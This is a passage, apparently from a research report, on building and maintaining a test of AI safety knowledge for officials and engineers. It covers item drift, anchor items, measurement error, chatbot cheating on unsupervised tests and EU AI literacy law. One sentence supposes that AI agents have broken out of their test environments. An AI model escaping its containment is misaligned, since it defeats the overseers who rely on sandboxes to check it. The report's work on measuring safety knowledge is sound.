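Drift also occurs in subjects whose answers never change. *Item Pool Maintenance in the Presence of Item Parameter Drift* (Bock, Muraki and Pfeiffenberger, 1988) examined ten years of data from the American College Board Physics Achievement Test. Some items became harder relative to the others and some became easier, depending on their topic. Bock and colleagues attributed this to changes in which parts of physics secondary schools emphasised, and found no drift in discrimination.

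Kingsbury and Wise note in *Creating a K-12 Adaptive Test* that the same researchers found no drift in an English test. The paper also describes a study in which 285 items from a professional licensing exam became harder over five years, perhaps because courses had changed their emphasis.

Kingsbury and Wise got more reassuring results when they re-estimated the difficulty of 2,359 mathematics items and 1,392 reading items for schoolchildren, on average 16 years after the original estimates. The old and new difficulties correlated at 0.97 in mathematics and 0.98 in reading, about as closely as estimates from two groups tested at the same time. Both researchers worked for the organisation that runs the tests, now called NWEA. NWEA's later *MAP Growth Item Parameter Drift Study* (2021) reported that between 4.2% and 6.9% of items looked unstable, but that the score scales as a whole did not.

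AI safety is unlikely to be as stable as school reading, because courses on it are new and a single news story can make an obscure idea familiar within weeks. The physics and licensing exams, where teaching changed, are probably the better guide.

### Answers that become wrong

In Hornberger's 2023 test of AI knowledge, the answer to one item was that people are better than AI at proving mathematical theorems. According to another item, a person could tell whether she was talking to an AI by making ironic remarks, because people understand irony better. By 2025, Bogart and colleagues had judged both items outdated.

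They pointed out that AI systems had since proved theorems and that modern language models understood irony quite well. Anyone still using the 2023 answer key would mark people down for knowing this.

Item statistics will eventually reveal an outdated answer key. Suppose 80% of the top scorers and 40% of the bottom scorers originally chose the official answer, so the item's discrimination was 0.40. Then three-quarters of those top scorers and a quarter of those bottom scorers learn what AI can now do and change their answer. Now only 20% of the top group and 30% of the bottom group choose it, and discrimination is −0.10. But the statistics stay the same until test-takers learn of the change, so someone who knows the subject has to check the key.

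Giving people the evidence in the stem and asking what follows from it is a better way to keep an item valid than adding a date. A date can keep the answer correct, but it turns the item into a question about history, as in "In 2022, were people better than AI at proving theorems?"

Old items can also have been faulty from the start. Bogart and colleagues removed two items because the items relied on a definition of "weak" and "strong" AI that did not match how people had used the terms.

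### When people need different knowledge

*Construct drift* occurs when what people need to know or do changes but the test still reflects the old requirements. Gui describes it in English tests for university applicants. These tests measure how well people read and write without help, but many students now use AI tools to read, translate and revise. A score can still measure unaided English accurately but be weaker evidence of how well a student will manage at university.

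Gui distinguishes construct drift from a flaw in the original design, since the test may have suited its purpose well when it was new. Developers who rely on the usual statistics can easily miss drift, because reliability can stay high and scores can still correlate with other tests that share the same outdated assumptions. Gui's paper is an argument without new data, so it does not show how much meaning English scores have lost.

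Knowledge of AI has already changed in a similar way. Verí observes that earlier frameworks for AI literacy did not need to cover decisions about what a system may access or change, but anyone who supervises an AI agent has to make them. A test written in 2021 could still have a correct answer key and a high alpha but leave out these decisions.

In the earlier example of officials who review AI systems, knowledge correlated at 0.5 with the quality of their reviews, and test scores accounted for about 20% of the variation in quality. If changes in the work lowered that correlation to 0.25, scores would account for only about 5%, even though every statistic that developers can calculate from the test answers could stay the same.

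### How many items would survive development

The cybersecurity team published the main results for its introductory test seven years after the project began. Assume that developers write all 25 items of an AI safety test at the start, take equally long to validate them and replace none. If a fraction *p* of the remaining items lapses each year, the number left after *t* years is 25(1 − *p*)^*t*:

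| Items lapsing each year | Left after 2 years | Left after 7 years | Time until half have lapsed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 24 | 22 | 34 years |
| 10% | 20 | 12 | 6.6 years |
| 34% | 11 | 1 | 1.7 years |

Nobody knows how quickly questions become outdated, but Bogart and colleagues' revision gives rough limits. They dropped 17 of the 30 questions they had taken from Hornberger's test within about two years of its publication. They called several questions outdated and gave the two examples above. The rate was about 3% a year if only those two had become outdated, and about 34% if all 17 had. The higher figure is certainly too high because they dropped some questions for being esoteric or off topic.

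The cost of upkeep depends heavily on this rate. At 10%, developers of a 25-item test would have to replace two or three items a year. At Sherman and colleagues' $21,756 per item, which is probably too high, replacing them would cost about $54,000 a year, compared with about $11,000 at 2%.

Items will also lapse at different rates. Suppose that 15 items test lasting principles and lapse at 2% a year, while ten are about current systems and lapse at 20%. After seven years, 13 of the items on principles would still work, but only two of those on current systems. Developers could avoid much of this waste by writing the items about current systems last.

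### A lasting core and a dated module

The two kinds of item could also go into separate parts of the test. A *core* would cover principles, such as why a model's good result means little if the model could not have failed. A shorter *module* would cover current systems and rules. It would have the year in its title, and the test's developers would replace it every year or two.

Jon Miller, who spent decades measuring how well Americans understand science, also preferred lasting ideas. In the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Science and the Educated American*, he points out that most adults over 35 could not have learned about stem cells or nanotechnology at school because the topics were too new. Few scientists would claim to know which science issues will be in the news in 25 years, but basic ideas help people understand such issues when they arise. For example, understanding the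 role of DNA in heredity, as surveys found about 44% of American adults did, helps people follow debates about research that did not exist when they were at school.

Political scientists have a more detailed way of sorting questions. Barabas, Jerit and colleagues (2014), in *The Question(s) of Political Knowledge*, analysed more than 300 questions from surveys. They separated *static* facts, which rarely change, from *surveillance* facts, which people learn by keeping up with events. They also separated general facts from facts about particular policies. Applied to AI safety, with invented examples, their scheme looks like this:

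| | General | About policy |
|---|---|---|
| Static | Why a system can do well on a measure and fail at its task | How a law differs from a company's voluntary commitment |
| Surveillance | Which tasks current models can do reliably | Which AI laws now apply in an official's country |

Barabas and colleagues classify facts by when they were established, but test developers need to know more about how long a fact will stay true. What an experiment found last month will still be what it found in ten years, whereas people were better than computers at understanding irony for decades and may no longer be. Developers would have to estimate how long each item will stay valid, which the cybersecurity experts found hard to separate from its importance.

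Answers that used to be correct would make good distractors in the dated module. *Anachro-Knowledge* (2025) studies outdated knowledge in politics, where a person may still name someone who has left office. Similarly, an official who thinks an AI can't understand irony may have learned something that used to be true. Choosing such an answer would suggest that the official once learned the subject and needs an update more than an introductory course.

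Dividing the test makes each part less reliable. The 25-item cybersecurity test had an alpha of 0.78. If a safety test had the same length and alpha, and its items were all equally correlated with each other, an 18-item core would have an alpha of about 0.72 and a seven-item module about 0.50. A ministry could use the module to find out what its staff as a group had missed, but not to judge individual staff members.

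### Anchor items and linked scores

A ministry that wants to know whether its staff are improving needs scores that stay comparable when the test questions change. Miller warns in the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Civic Scientific Literacy* that if researchers revise a measure too often, or without planned links between versions, they may not be able to tell real change from changes in the measure.

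Developers usually make these links with *anchor items*, which they keep unchanged across versions. ACT, the organisation behind an American college admissions test, explains the method in *Finding Stability* (2022). Developers estimate each anchor's difficulty separately for the old and new groups, then use the differences to put both sets of scores on one scale.

Suppose two versions share eight anchors. Each analysis sets the average ability of its own group at zero, so if the new group is more able, the anchors will look easier. Seven of them look easier by 0.2, which suggests that the new group is ahead by 0.2 in ability. The eighth, the park item, has become famous and looks easier by 1.2. The average of all eight is 0.325, so including the park item would exaggerate the new group's advantage by more than half.

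Developers therefore check the anchors for drift and usually leave the unstable ones out of the calculation. *How much item drift is too much?*, by O'Neill, Peabody and colleagues, describes the practice at two American medical certification boards. The boards review an anchor if its difficulty has moved by more than 0.6 logits, the unit of *a*(θ − *b*) in the two-parameter model. This usually flags fewer than 15% of anchors. The item whose chance of a correct answer rose from 0.35 to 0.65 moved by 1.2 logits, twice the threshold.

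That rule would be hard to apply to a test that few people take. With 100 people taking each version, chance can easily move a medium item's estimated difficulty by 0.5 logits, while with 400 people the shift would rarely exceed 0.3. A team that could recruit only 100 people a year might have to combine several years of answers, and the item might drift again in the meantime.

Sukin (2010) notes in the dissertation *Item Parameter Drift as an Indication of Differential Opportunity to Learn* that leaving out an anchor is a difficult decision, especially because it can affect how well the anchors represent the test's content. If the only anchor about evaluating models gets easier, dropping it leaves that topic out of the comparison. The dissertation's title also suggests that drift may come from better teaching. If the anchor became easier because officials took a good course on evaluation,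 removing it would hide part of what they learned.

Linking fails if all the anchors drift together. A person's chance of a correct answer depends on θ − *b*, so lowering every *b* by 0.5 has the same effect on the answers as raising everyone's ability by 0.5. If a popular film explained every idea in the core, developers could not tell from the scores alone whether viewers had understood the ideas or just remembered the examples. To find out, they could give some people new scenarios or ask them to explain their answers.

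Anchors also have to stay secret, because people who had practised them would make the whole group look better. Trainers could not use them as teaching examples, although discussing wrong answers is one of the main benefits of a concept inventory. A developer could release other items for teaching, but would then need to write more items.

### Expert reviews and item banks

The safeguard that takes the least work is to have experts review the items on a fixed schedule. If five experts each spent ten minutes on every item of a 25-item test, a review would take about 21 hours in total. The experts should answer each item before seeing the key. They should also say whether the item still covers something test-takers need to know, because construct drift can occur even when the key is still correct.

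Developers could make reviews easier by writing down why each answer is correct and what would make it wrong. For the theorem item, they might have written "AI proves a major theorem that people could not" as the event that would make the answer wrong. If that happened in November, anyone who saw the news could withdraw the item at once, rather than leave the wrong key in use until the next annual review in October. Scores from before the proof would not need correcting, because the official answer was right at the time.

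Large testing programmes monitor their items continuously. *Analytics for Quality Assurance for Item Pools (AQuAP)* (von Davier, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes how Duolingo maintains its English test. AI drafts items to experts' specifications, people check them for quality and bias, and test-takers try them out. A dashboard then tracks data such as each item's age, difficulty and response times, and how often test-takers see it. Abnormal response times can suggest that an item has leaked. People still decide which items to retire.

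The dashboard also shows the *effective bank size*, which is the number of items in the bank divided by the number in one test. Von Davier and colleagues recommend at least 20 for a high-stakes test. A 25-item test would need a bank of 500 items, which would cost nearly $11 million at Sherman and colleagues' price. But if the software relies heavily on a few items, a bank with an effective size of 40 may offer only as much variety as one of 10.

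Some exams need even more items. *Preventing the bankruptcy of an item bank* (2006) describes a school exam programme with banks of about 3,000 to 4,000 items and plans to add 1,000 a year until they reached 10,000.

AI could draft AI safety items more cheaply, but developers would still have to collect real mistakes to use as distractors and try out the items. Two or three versions (50 to 75 items) could be enough for an inventory that compares courses, because test-takers would have less reason to memorise and share the answers. Continuous monitoring would add little at that scale, since a few dozen answers a month are too few to distinguish drift from chance.

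### How an AI governance certificate keeps up

Organisations that certify professionals usually base their exams on a *job analysis*. They ask people in the occupation which tasks they do and how important each task is, then use the answers to decide what the exam should cover. Repeating the analysis every few years is the most direct way to find construct drift, because it starts with the work people do instead of the existing test.

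The International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP) offers a certificate for people who oversee how organisations use AI. The certificate mostly covers law and company procedures, not technical safety, but it has to keep up with the same field. When IAPP released the first exam outline, it expected to review it every six months. IAPP's *AIGP Body of Knowledge and Exam Blueprint* (2025) sets out a yearly cycle instead. A board of subject experts reviews the outline and announces any changes at least 90 days before they reach the exam.

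In the February 2025 revision, the board reduced the outline's seven sections to four, according to IAPP's *Q1 2025 Annual Updates*. It added topics such as the different responsibilities of companies that develop AI and those that deploy it, and a US government programme for measuring AI safety. It removed the history of AI, material it considered too technical, laws not yet adopted and a section on unresolved issues. In the next update, which took effect on 2 February 2026, the board expanded the part about the EU's AI Act to include other AI laws that had since passed, according to IAPP's *Artificial Intelligence Governance Professional*.

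IAPP typically changes 10–15% of the questions on each version of the exam every year. If it chose which questions to replace regardless of their age, 32–48% of a version's original questions would remain after seven years. The yearly rate is close to the 10% in the example above, but it does not show how quickly questions become wrong. IAPP also retires questions because they are old, and a certification exam has to replace questions that candidates may have shared.

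The exam has 85 scored questions and 15 unscored ones. Testing organisations commonly use unscored questions to try out new items, and 15 would be about enough to supply a year's replacements. A 25-item inventory could test replacements the same way by adding three or four unscored items. Its developers would get data on them without recruiting more test-takers, but every test would take slightly longer.

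### Whether a lasting core leaves out too much

A stable core may leave out what matters most now. The IAPP board made its exam easier to maintain when it removed proposed laws and unresolved issues, but an official advising on a proposed law needs to know about both. In AI safety, much of the urgent knowledge is about what the latest systems can do and how they have failed. Someone could know every principle in the core and still approve an agent because she had not heard that similar agents had recently broken out of their test environments.

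The dated module addresses part of this objection because it can cover recent incidents and capabilities. People can also look up facts more easily than they can acquire the understanding to interpret them. The IAPP board argued similarly when it left out the laws of individual US states, saying that people subject to one would learn its requirements. In *AI literacy*, Hornberger (2025) asks whether a stable measure is possible when AI changes so quickly, but warns that a definition restricted to "the newest trend" will not be enough in the long term.

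This reply assumes that people who understand the principles can apply them to new systems. That needs testing, because physics students who could state Newton's laws often failed to apply them. Developers could test it with each new module. They would write the module after finalizing the core, include short descriptions of recent systems so that nobody needs to have followed the news, and then give people both parts. If the core measures understanding that carries over to new systems, people who do well on it should also do better on the module.

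With alphas of 0.72 and 0.50, measurement error would limit the correlation between the two parts to about √(0.72 × 0.50), or 0.60, even if they measured exactly the same thing. If the correlation fell steadily from 0.5 to 0.2 over several modules of similar quality, that would be a warning that the core no longer covers what people need to understand new systems, even if all its answers are still correct.

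## Testing practitioners and policymakers

To find out whether a lasting core predicts scores on new modules, developers would need a few hundred people to take both. Physics teachers can find that many by using half an hour of a lecture. Engineers and officials take no common course, so there is no obvious time to test them and no syllabus setting out what they should know. They are also busy, and nobody can make legislators take a test. Legislators have little incentive to volunteer, since a good score would gain them little and the press could report a bad one.

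### How many officials surveys have reached

For *How New Issues Become Polarized*, Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff emailed 7,355 American state legislators about AI policy in December 2021. They heard back from 129 legislative offices in 44 states, or about 2%. That is far below the 10% of experts who answered Field, and close to the 1% of instructors who replied to the cybersecurity team's cold emails. Because the researchers counted offices, some of the answers may have come from aides, which would matter more in a knowledge test than in an opinion survey.

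Local officials have been easier to reach. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) reports surveys of randomly sampled elected officials from counties, towns and townships. The non-profit CivicPulse drew the samples and collected 524 complete responses in 2022 and 504 in 2023. The paper's description of the sample gives no response rate.

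Neither survey seems to have tested what officials knew. Jacobson and colleagues asked about prior knowledge of AI, apparently as a self-rating. Hatz and colleagues asked officials whether they would feel adequately informed if they had to make decisions about AI, and a little over half said no. This suggests that many officials would like more information, but it doesn't show which of them need it, since self-ratings have hardly matched test scores elsewhere. In addition, 57% of officials thought their local government was unlikely to face decisions about AI in the next few years, so they would have little reason to spend half an hour on a test.

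British members of parliament (MPs) have answered knowledge questions, though only a few at a time. In 2011, 40% of 97 MPs correctly gave the chance of two heads in two coin tosses as 25%. When the Royal Statistical Society repeated the question ten years later, 52% of 101 MPs got it right, according to Masters in *Behind the numbers*.

The Society also asked how likely a person who tests positive for a virus is to have it, if one in 1,000 uninfected people tests positive. The correct answer was that there was not enough information, because the likelihood also depends on how common the virus is and how often the test misses it. People need similar reasoning to interpret an AI model passing a safety test. Only 16% of MPs answered the question correctly, compared with the 20% expected from guessing among the five answers. The format may partly explain the low score, since the cybersecurity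 team found that people avoid a correct answer that works like "none of the above".

In *Publics and UK parliamentarians underestimate the urgency*, Kenny and Geese (2025) asked 100 MPs one question: according to a well-publicised United Nations climate report, when did global emissions have to peak for a realistic chance of limiting warming to 1.5°C? The Tyndall Centre's *MPs and public overestimate time left for climate action, study finds* reports that fewer than 15% chose 2025, the earliest of the six years offered.

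These polls suggest that about 100 of the 650 MPs will answer a few factual questions for a polling company, but they do not show that MPs would answer 25 questions.

### One test for an engineer and a legislator

An engineer may have to design a safety test, while a legislator may only have to question the company that ran it. Both need to understand that a good result means little if nothing could have gone wrong. Developers could test this idea with a different scenario for each job, as in these invented examples:

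| Test-taker | Scenario | What she has to notice |
|---|---|---|
| Engineer | A model deleted no files in 500 test runs. The test account had no permission to delete files. | The runs do not show what the model would do with permission |
| Hospital manager | A tool that reads scans raised no false alarms in 500 cases. Every patient in the trial had a tumour. | A false alarm was impossible |
| Legislator | A company tells a committee that nobody has reported its chatbot for giving children dangerous advice. It has no way of receiving such reports. | The company would not know if it had happened |

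People are more likely to take a question seriously, and less likely to be confused by its vocabulary, if it resembles their own work. There was also weak evidence from the Navy trainees that scenarios from people's own field better predict how they perform. But scores on different scenarios are not comparable. If a legislator gets six of her eight scenarios right and an engineer gets six of his, they may understand the idea equally well, or her scenarios may have been easier.

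A shared core of items makes comparison possible, but those items would be hard to check for fairness because the usual method compares people with equal total scores. If 129 legislators took a 25-item test, there would be an average of only about five people at each of the 26 possible scores. Developers would probably have to rely on cognitive interviews with legislators instead.

A core that suits legislators may also be too easy for engineers. For example, an item might have a discrimination *a* of 1.2 and a difficulty *b* of 0. If legislators average −0.5 on the ability scale and engineers average 1.5, a typical legislator has about a 35% chance of answering correctly and a typical engineer about 86%. The item would distinguish the two groups well, but it would do little to identify which engineers understand the idea.

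The most practical design is therefore a short core in plain language followed by scenarios for each job, with the two parts scored separately. The scenarios could also serve as the dated module, because developers would have to rewrite both regularly. A ministry could compare its lawyers with its engineers on the core and use the scenarios to decide what to teach each group.

### The error for one person and for a group

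Suppose that scores on a 25-item test have a standard deviation of 5 and a reliability of 0.8. The *standard error of measurement*, which is how far a person's score typically falls from her true score, is

5 × √(1 − 0.8) = 2.2 items.

A 95% range is about twice as wide in each direction, or ±4.4. An official who gets 20 right could have a true score anywhere from about 16 to 24. (The method that Jorion and colleagues used gives a slightly smaller error of 2.0, because it first moves each estimate towards the group average.)

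The error is larger when comparing two people because both scores are uncertain. It becomes √2 × 2.2, or 3.2, so two officials' scores have to differ by more than 6 points before chance is an unlikely explanation. The same applies when comparing one official's scores before and after a course.

A pass mark of, say, 18 would not help, because someone with a true score of 16 would pass about a quarter of the time, and someone with a true score of 19 would fail about as often. The test would need about 56 items of the same quality to reach a reliability of 0.9, the usual minimum for high-stakes tests.

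The average of 100 people is much more precise, with a standard error of 5/√100 = 0.5 and a 95% range of about ±1. If 30 of the 100 choose a distractor, probably between 21% and 39% of the wider group would choose it.

| Use | What this precision allows |
|---|---|
| Judging a course | A gain of 2 points is clear if about 100 people take the test |
| Describing a group | The average is accurate to about 1 point, if the people tested are typical |
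| Diagnosing one person | A wrong answer can start a conversation but cannot settle what she believes |
| Certifying or selecting people | Too many people near the pass mark would land on the wrong side of it |

The test is therefore precise enough only for the two group uses. When describing a group, who responds can matter more than how many respond. An average from 129 legislators would have a standard error of 0.44 points. But if the 2% who responded scored 2 points higher than the rest would have, the estimate would be almost 2 points too high, and emailing twice as many legislators would not correct it. A ministry that tests everyone on a training course avoids this problem.

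Only the group averages are precise, so nobody needs to take the whole test. Hatz and colleagues gave each local official a random selection of questions, such as five of the 15 on federal policy. Answering a random 10 of the 25 items would take each official less than half as long, and the standard error of the average for 100 people would rise only from 0.5 to about 0.6, provided the items are about equally related. Individual scores would be too unreliable to use, so there would be less risk of anyone misusing them. A polling company could spread the items over several surveys of MPs.

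### Leaked items and help from AI

Leaked test items do more damage to group averages than to individual scores. Someone who would normally get 14 of 25 items right will score about 16 if she has seen the answers to five of them. For one person, the extra 2 points are no bigger than the ordinary error in a score. But if a trainer rehearsed those five items with 100 people, their average would rise by about 2 points, four times its standard error, and the course would look successful.

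AI systems have made unsupervised testing harder to defend. In *Multilingual Performance of a Multimodal Artificial Intelligence System*, Kortemeyer, Babayeva and colleagues (2025) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o screenshots of 54 physics inventories in up to 35 languages. It averaged 71% in English. On the Force Concept Inventory, its scores ranged from 20% in Punjabi, no better than guessing, to 74% in Portuguese and Polish. Across all inventories and languages, it scored 81% on text-only items but 49% on items that required interpreting an image.

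Images remained a weakness for AI models in mid-2025. *Multimodal large language models and physics visual tasks* (Polverini and Gregorcic, 2025) tested 15 models on 102 inventory items with images, and their scores ranged from about 21% to 76%.

The models might have seen these inventories in training, since many of the questions had been public for years. Tufino, Giovanzana and colleagues (2026), in *Performance and failure modes of AI chatbots on a novel concept inventory*, avoided that problem by using a new 21-item test on relative motion that had never been online. They gave each item to three models 30 times, in December 2025 and January 2026:

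| Test-taker | Average score |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 97% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 89% |
| GPT-5.2, with its reasoning mode off | 73% |
| GPT-5.2, with its reasoning mode on | 85–86% |
| 267 first-year physics students | 62% |

Most of the models' mistakes came from misreading drawings. Later models also do well on much harder problems. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) reports that most of the supposed errors experts audited on six advanced physics benchmarks came from faulty questions or grading. After corrections, GPT-5.6-Sol's score rose from 47% to 79% on one benchmark and from 61% to 87% on another.

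Keeping an AI safety test secret would stop people from memorising its answers but not from pasting the questions into a chatbot. The questions would mostly be short pieces of text, which even GPT-4o handled fairly well. If one in ten people used a chatbot and scored 24 instead of 14, the group's average would rise by one point. The error would be worse if more people did this after a course than before it, because the increase in scores would look like learning.

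Wrong answers could sometimes reveal that a model had taken the test. On a question about a drone crossing a river, GPT-5.2 chose the same wrong answer in all 30 attempts. About 84% of the students got that question right, and those who didn't were more likely to choose a different wrong answer. But a model that scores 97% makes very few mistakes that could identify it, and another model may make different ones.

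Tufino and colleagues recommend supervised, in-person testing. For officials, the easiest times to do this are the first and last half-hour of a training course. Anonymous online testing may still be good enough for a rough picture of a group, since people have less reason to cheat when nobody will see their names and scores. Developers should also be careful with their drafts. To keep the test items confidential, Kortemeyer and colleagues ran GPT-4o under a university contract that kept their data out of training.

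Officials can use chatbots at work, so arguably they should be allowed to use them on the test. The test would then measure how well a person and a chatbot perform together, which is worth knowing. But in an actual meeting, the official first has to notice that something in a company's claim needs checking, while an item with a scenario and four choices already points to the issue. A test that allows AI should therefore give people a long document and ask what is wrong with it.

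### Three studies that are still missing

Developers would need three more kinds of evidence to show that a test measures understanding of AI safety, and it makes sense to start with the kind that takes the fewest resources to collect.

Test developers could start by comparing groups whose scores ought to differ. People who evaluate AI models for a living should do better than machine-learning engineers who do not, and those engineers should do better than officials with no technical training. The first comparison is more informative because the two groups have similar education and vocabulary. About 65 people in each group would usually be enough to detect a difference of 2.5 points. Developers should also test people who follow AI news closely but have never worked on AI. If they score as well as the evaluators, the test probably measures how much people have read. Since safety researchers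 tend to be more worried about AI than other experts, developers would also have to check that the evaluators do better on items where the alarming answer is wrong.

The next study would test people before and after training. A ministry could randomly choose half its staff to take a course now and the other half to take it later, and test everyone twice. If scores before and after correlate at about 0.7, 50 people in each half would usually be enough to detect an effect of 2 points. The second test should use new scenarios the trainers have not seen. If scores do not rise, either the course or the test has failed, so the researchers also need another measure of learning, such as interviews with some staff.

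The most important study would test whether scores predict good judgement on realistic cases. Researchers could give people a ten-page safety report on an AI system and ask whether they would approve the system and what they would ask the company first. The report would contain several planted faults, such as relying on a test the model could not have failed or giving results for an older version of the model. METR's reviews of real company reports would be a good source of such faults.

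Experts who had not seen the test scores would mark the answers against a list prepared in advance. Each person should also read at least one sound report, because otherwise someone who objects to everything would look like an expert. Several reports would be better than two, since a person may do well on one just by knowing its subject.

Researchers would then check whether test scores predict these marks better than job title, years of experience and general reasoning ability do. If they do not, a ministry could skip the test. With 200 people, an observed correlation of 0.3 would be compatible with a true value between about 0.17 and 0.42. A correlation in that range would show that the test measures something useful, but it would be too weak to justify choosing a reviewer by score.

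### What EU law requires

Article 4 of the European Union's AI Act creates some demand for this kind of knowledge. It applies to *providers*, which supply AI systems, and *deployers*, which use them. The original version required both to ensure that their staff had sufficient AI literacy. According to Ropes & Gray's *Five takeaways from the EU Commission's AI literacy Q&As*, regulators were due to start enforcing it on 3 August 2026.

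A weaker version took effect on 27 July, a week before that date, as the law firm Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) reports. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) now requires organisations to "take measures to support the development of AI literacy of their staff". It adds that they do not have to guarantee any particular level of literacy in any individual. According to its preamble, a strict duty would not suit every organisation and would burden smaller companies most.

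An employer can therefore comply without testing anyone. Article 4 creates demand mainly for training, and the European Commission's *Revamped repository of AI literacy practices* lists more than 40 examples, such as courses and workshops. A test could help employers choose between courses and meet the requirement to take account of what their staff already know and how they will use AI.

The amended article also requires the European Artificial Intelligence Board, which advises on the Act, to recommend common objectives for AI literacy. These could give test developers something closer to a syllabus. But literacy is broader than safety, and Article 4, which covers people who work with AI systems, does not require legislators to understand the systems they regulate.

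### Hiring and political attacks

Some employers would probably want to use the test for hiring, as many did with the cybersecurity tests. If one candidate scores 19 and another 16, the error calculated above means there is about a one in five chance that the lower scorer understands more. Candidates would also have a strong reason to find leaked items or use a chatbot.

Genz argues that concept inventories do not test ability and should have few or no consequences for the people who take them. He warns that using such tests for entrance exams encourages memorisation and teaching to the test. Developers could write terms of use that forbid using the tests for hiring, but it would be more effective to send employers only averages for groups of 20 or more, so that they cannot rank candidates by individual scores.

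Politicians have a different reason to worry, because their results can be used to mock their party. After the coin question, *Nearly half of MPs still can't do basic maths* (2022), a post on the political blog Guido Fawkes, joked that the Conservatives' weaker grasp of numbers explained why taxes were rising, although 50% of Conservative MPs and 53% of Labour MPs had answered correctly. With about 50 members of one party and 30 of the other, chance alone could easily produce a gap of 20 points. Masters had pointed out that the difference could be due to sampling.

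Campaigners can use such results too. In April 2025, YouGov asked 108 MPs about net zero for the ECIU, a British climate and energy group. Two-thirds recognised that reaching net zero is essential to stop climate change, and only 10% said the opposite. Johnstone's *Confusion among MPs over net zero* presented this as a shortfall. A safety organisation could use test results this way against legislators who voted against its bill, as could an AI company against those who voted for one.

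The risk is growing as AI becomes a more partisan subject, a shift that Jacobson and colleagues found had begun in American states. If legislators expect ridicule, even fewer than 2% may take part. The test's developers could promise not to publish results by party, and they should choose carefully who runs it. Republican legislators valued the views of private companies much more than Democrats did, but both parties on average ranked academics second out of seven groups to listen to on AI's ethical and social effects. A university would therefore probably be a safer host than a company or a campaign group.
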